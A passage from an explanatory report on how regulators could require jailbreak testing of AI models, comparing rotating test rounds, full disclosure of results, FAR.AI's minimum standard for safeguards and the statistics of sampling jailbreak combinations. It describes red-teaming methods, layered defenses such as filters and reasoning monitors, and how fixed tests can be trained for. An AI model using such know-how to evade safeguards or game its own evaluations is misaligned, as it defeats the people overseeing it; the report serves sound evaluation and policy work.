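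Independent review matters because companies that build models take part in the project. The researchers include people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft, and two of the eight tested models come from Google. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and the rule for selecting models was public and fairly mechanical. But if a law made the benchmark compulsory, a competitor with a bad score could reasonably ask for an audit by someone outside the consortium.

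SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train for specific tasks, and forbids them to train on its tests. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Rules for a required benchmark set could adopt the same compromise.

### Alternatives to a fixed set

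#### Rotating tests

An outside organization could write new requests and attacks for every round. This would make training for a particular test pointless and keep the set up to date, but results could not be compared across rounds unless the rounds shared some requests or attacks.

Suppose an unchanged model has an ASR of 12% in the first round and 20% in the second. The second round must be harder, so a new model with an ASR of 15% in that round would be safer than the old one, even though 15% is higher than the published 12%. Each round therefore needs a few unchanged older models for comparison. This is easy with open-weight models but harder with closed ones, which companies update and withdraw.

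#### Disclosure of every test

Instead of running a required set of benchmarks, developers could publish the result of every jailbreak test they run. They could still choose tests that suit their products, but readers would also see the less flattering results. The EU code comes close to this, but developers report only relevant results, and they report them to a regulator.

Under a full-disclosure rule, a developer that expects a bad result can avoid running the test, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the list of results is complete. Inspections or whistleblowers could expose a missing result, but a required benchmark set is much easier to enforce because everyone knows in advance which results to expect. The two rules work well together because the required set covers tests that a developer would rather not run, and full disclosure covers the others.

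#### A minimum standard for safeguards

Regulators could also require safeguards to meet a minimum standard, rather than compare percentages. FAR.AI proposes one in its *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared the cost of breaking four companies' models. Under the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discoverable combination of common jailbreak techniques should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties. FAR.AI tests this with the leaderboard's 75% threshold. The standard has no legal force.

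FAR.AI doesn't prescribe how to reach this level, but it recommends several layers of protection, including filters on requests and responses, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. It mainly argues that several companies already use such defenses, so others have little excuse for failing.

A pass-or-fail standard leaves developers few figures to choose from, but it hides differences between models. It also gives a company no reason to improve once it has passed. FAR.AI stresses that passing doesn't prove that a model is secure, and it plans to add attacks that adapt to the model's answers in later versions. Like the leaderboard, the standard has no limit on over-refusal.

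The standard is harder to train for than a fixed list of prompts. FAR.AI starts with 67 techniques, which form more than 100 million valid combinations, and draws 1,000 of these at random. It could draw a new sample for every test. A developer can't train a model on every combination, and a model that learned to resist the techniques in general would be safer against common attacks.

However, a sample of 1,000 can miss many working jailbreaks. If one combination in a thousand worked reliably against a model, there would be at least 100,000 working jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 37% of the time. FAR.AI's hand-picked attacks lower this risk, and regulators could lower it further with larger samples, at a higher cost.

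A law could also require particular safeguards, such as a filter on responses. Inspectors could easily check whether a company has a filter, but they would have to attack it to find out whether it works. A law that requires safeguards therefore still needs a jailbreak test chosen by someone other than the developer.
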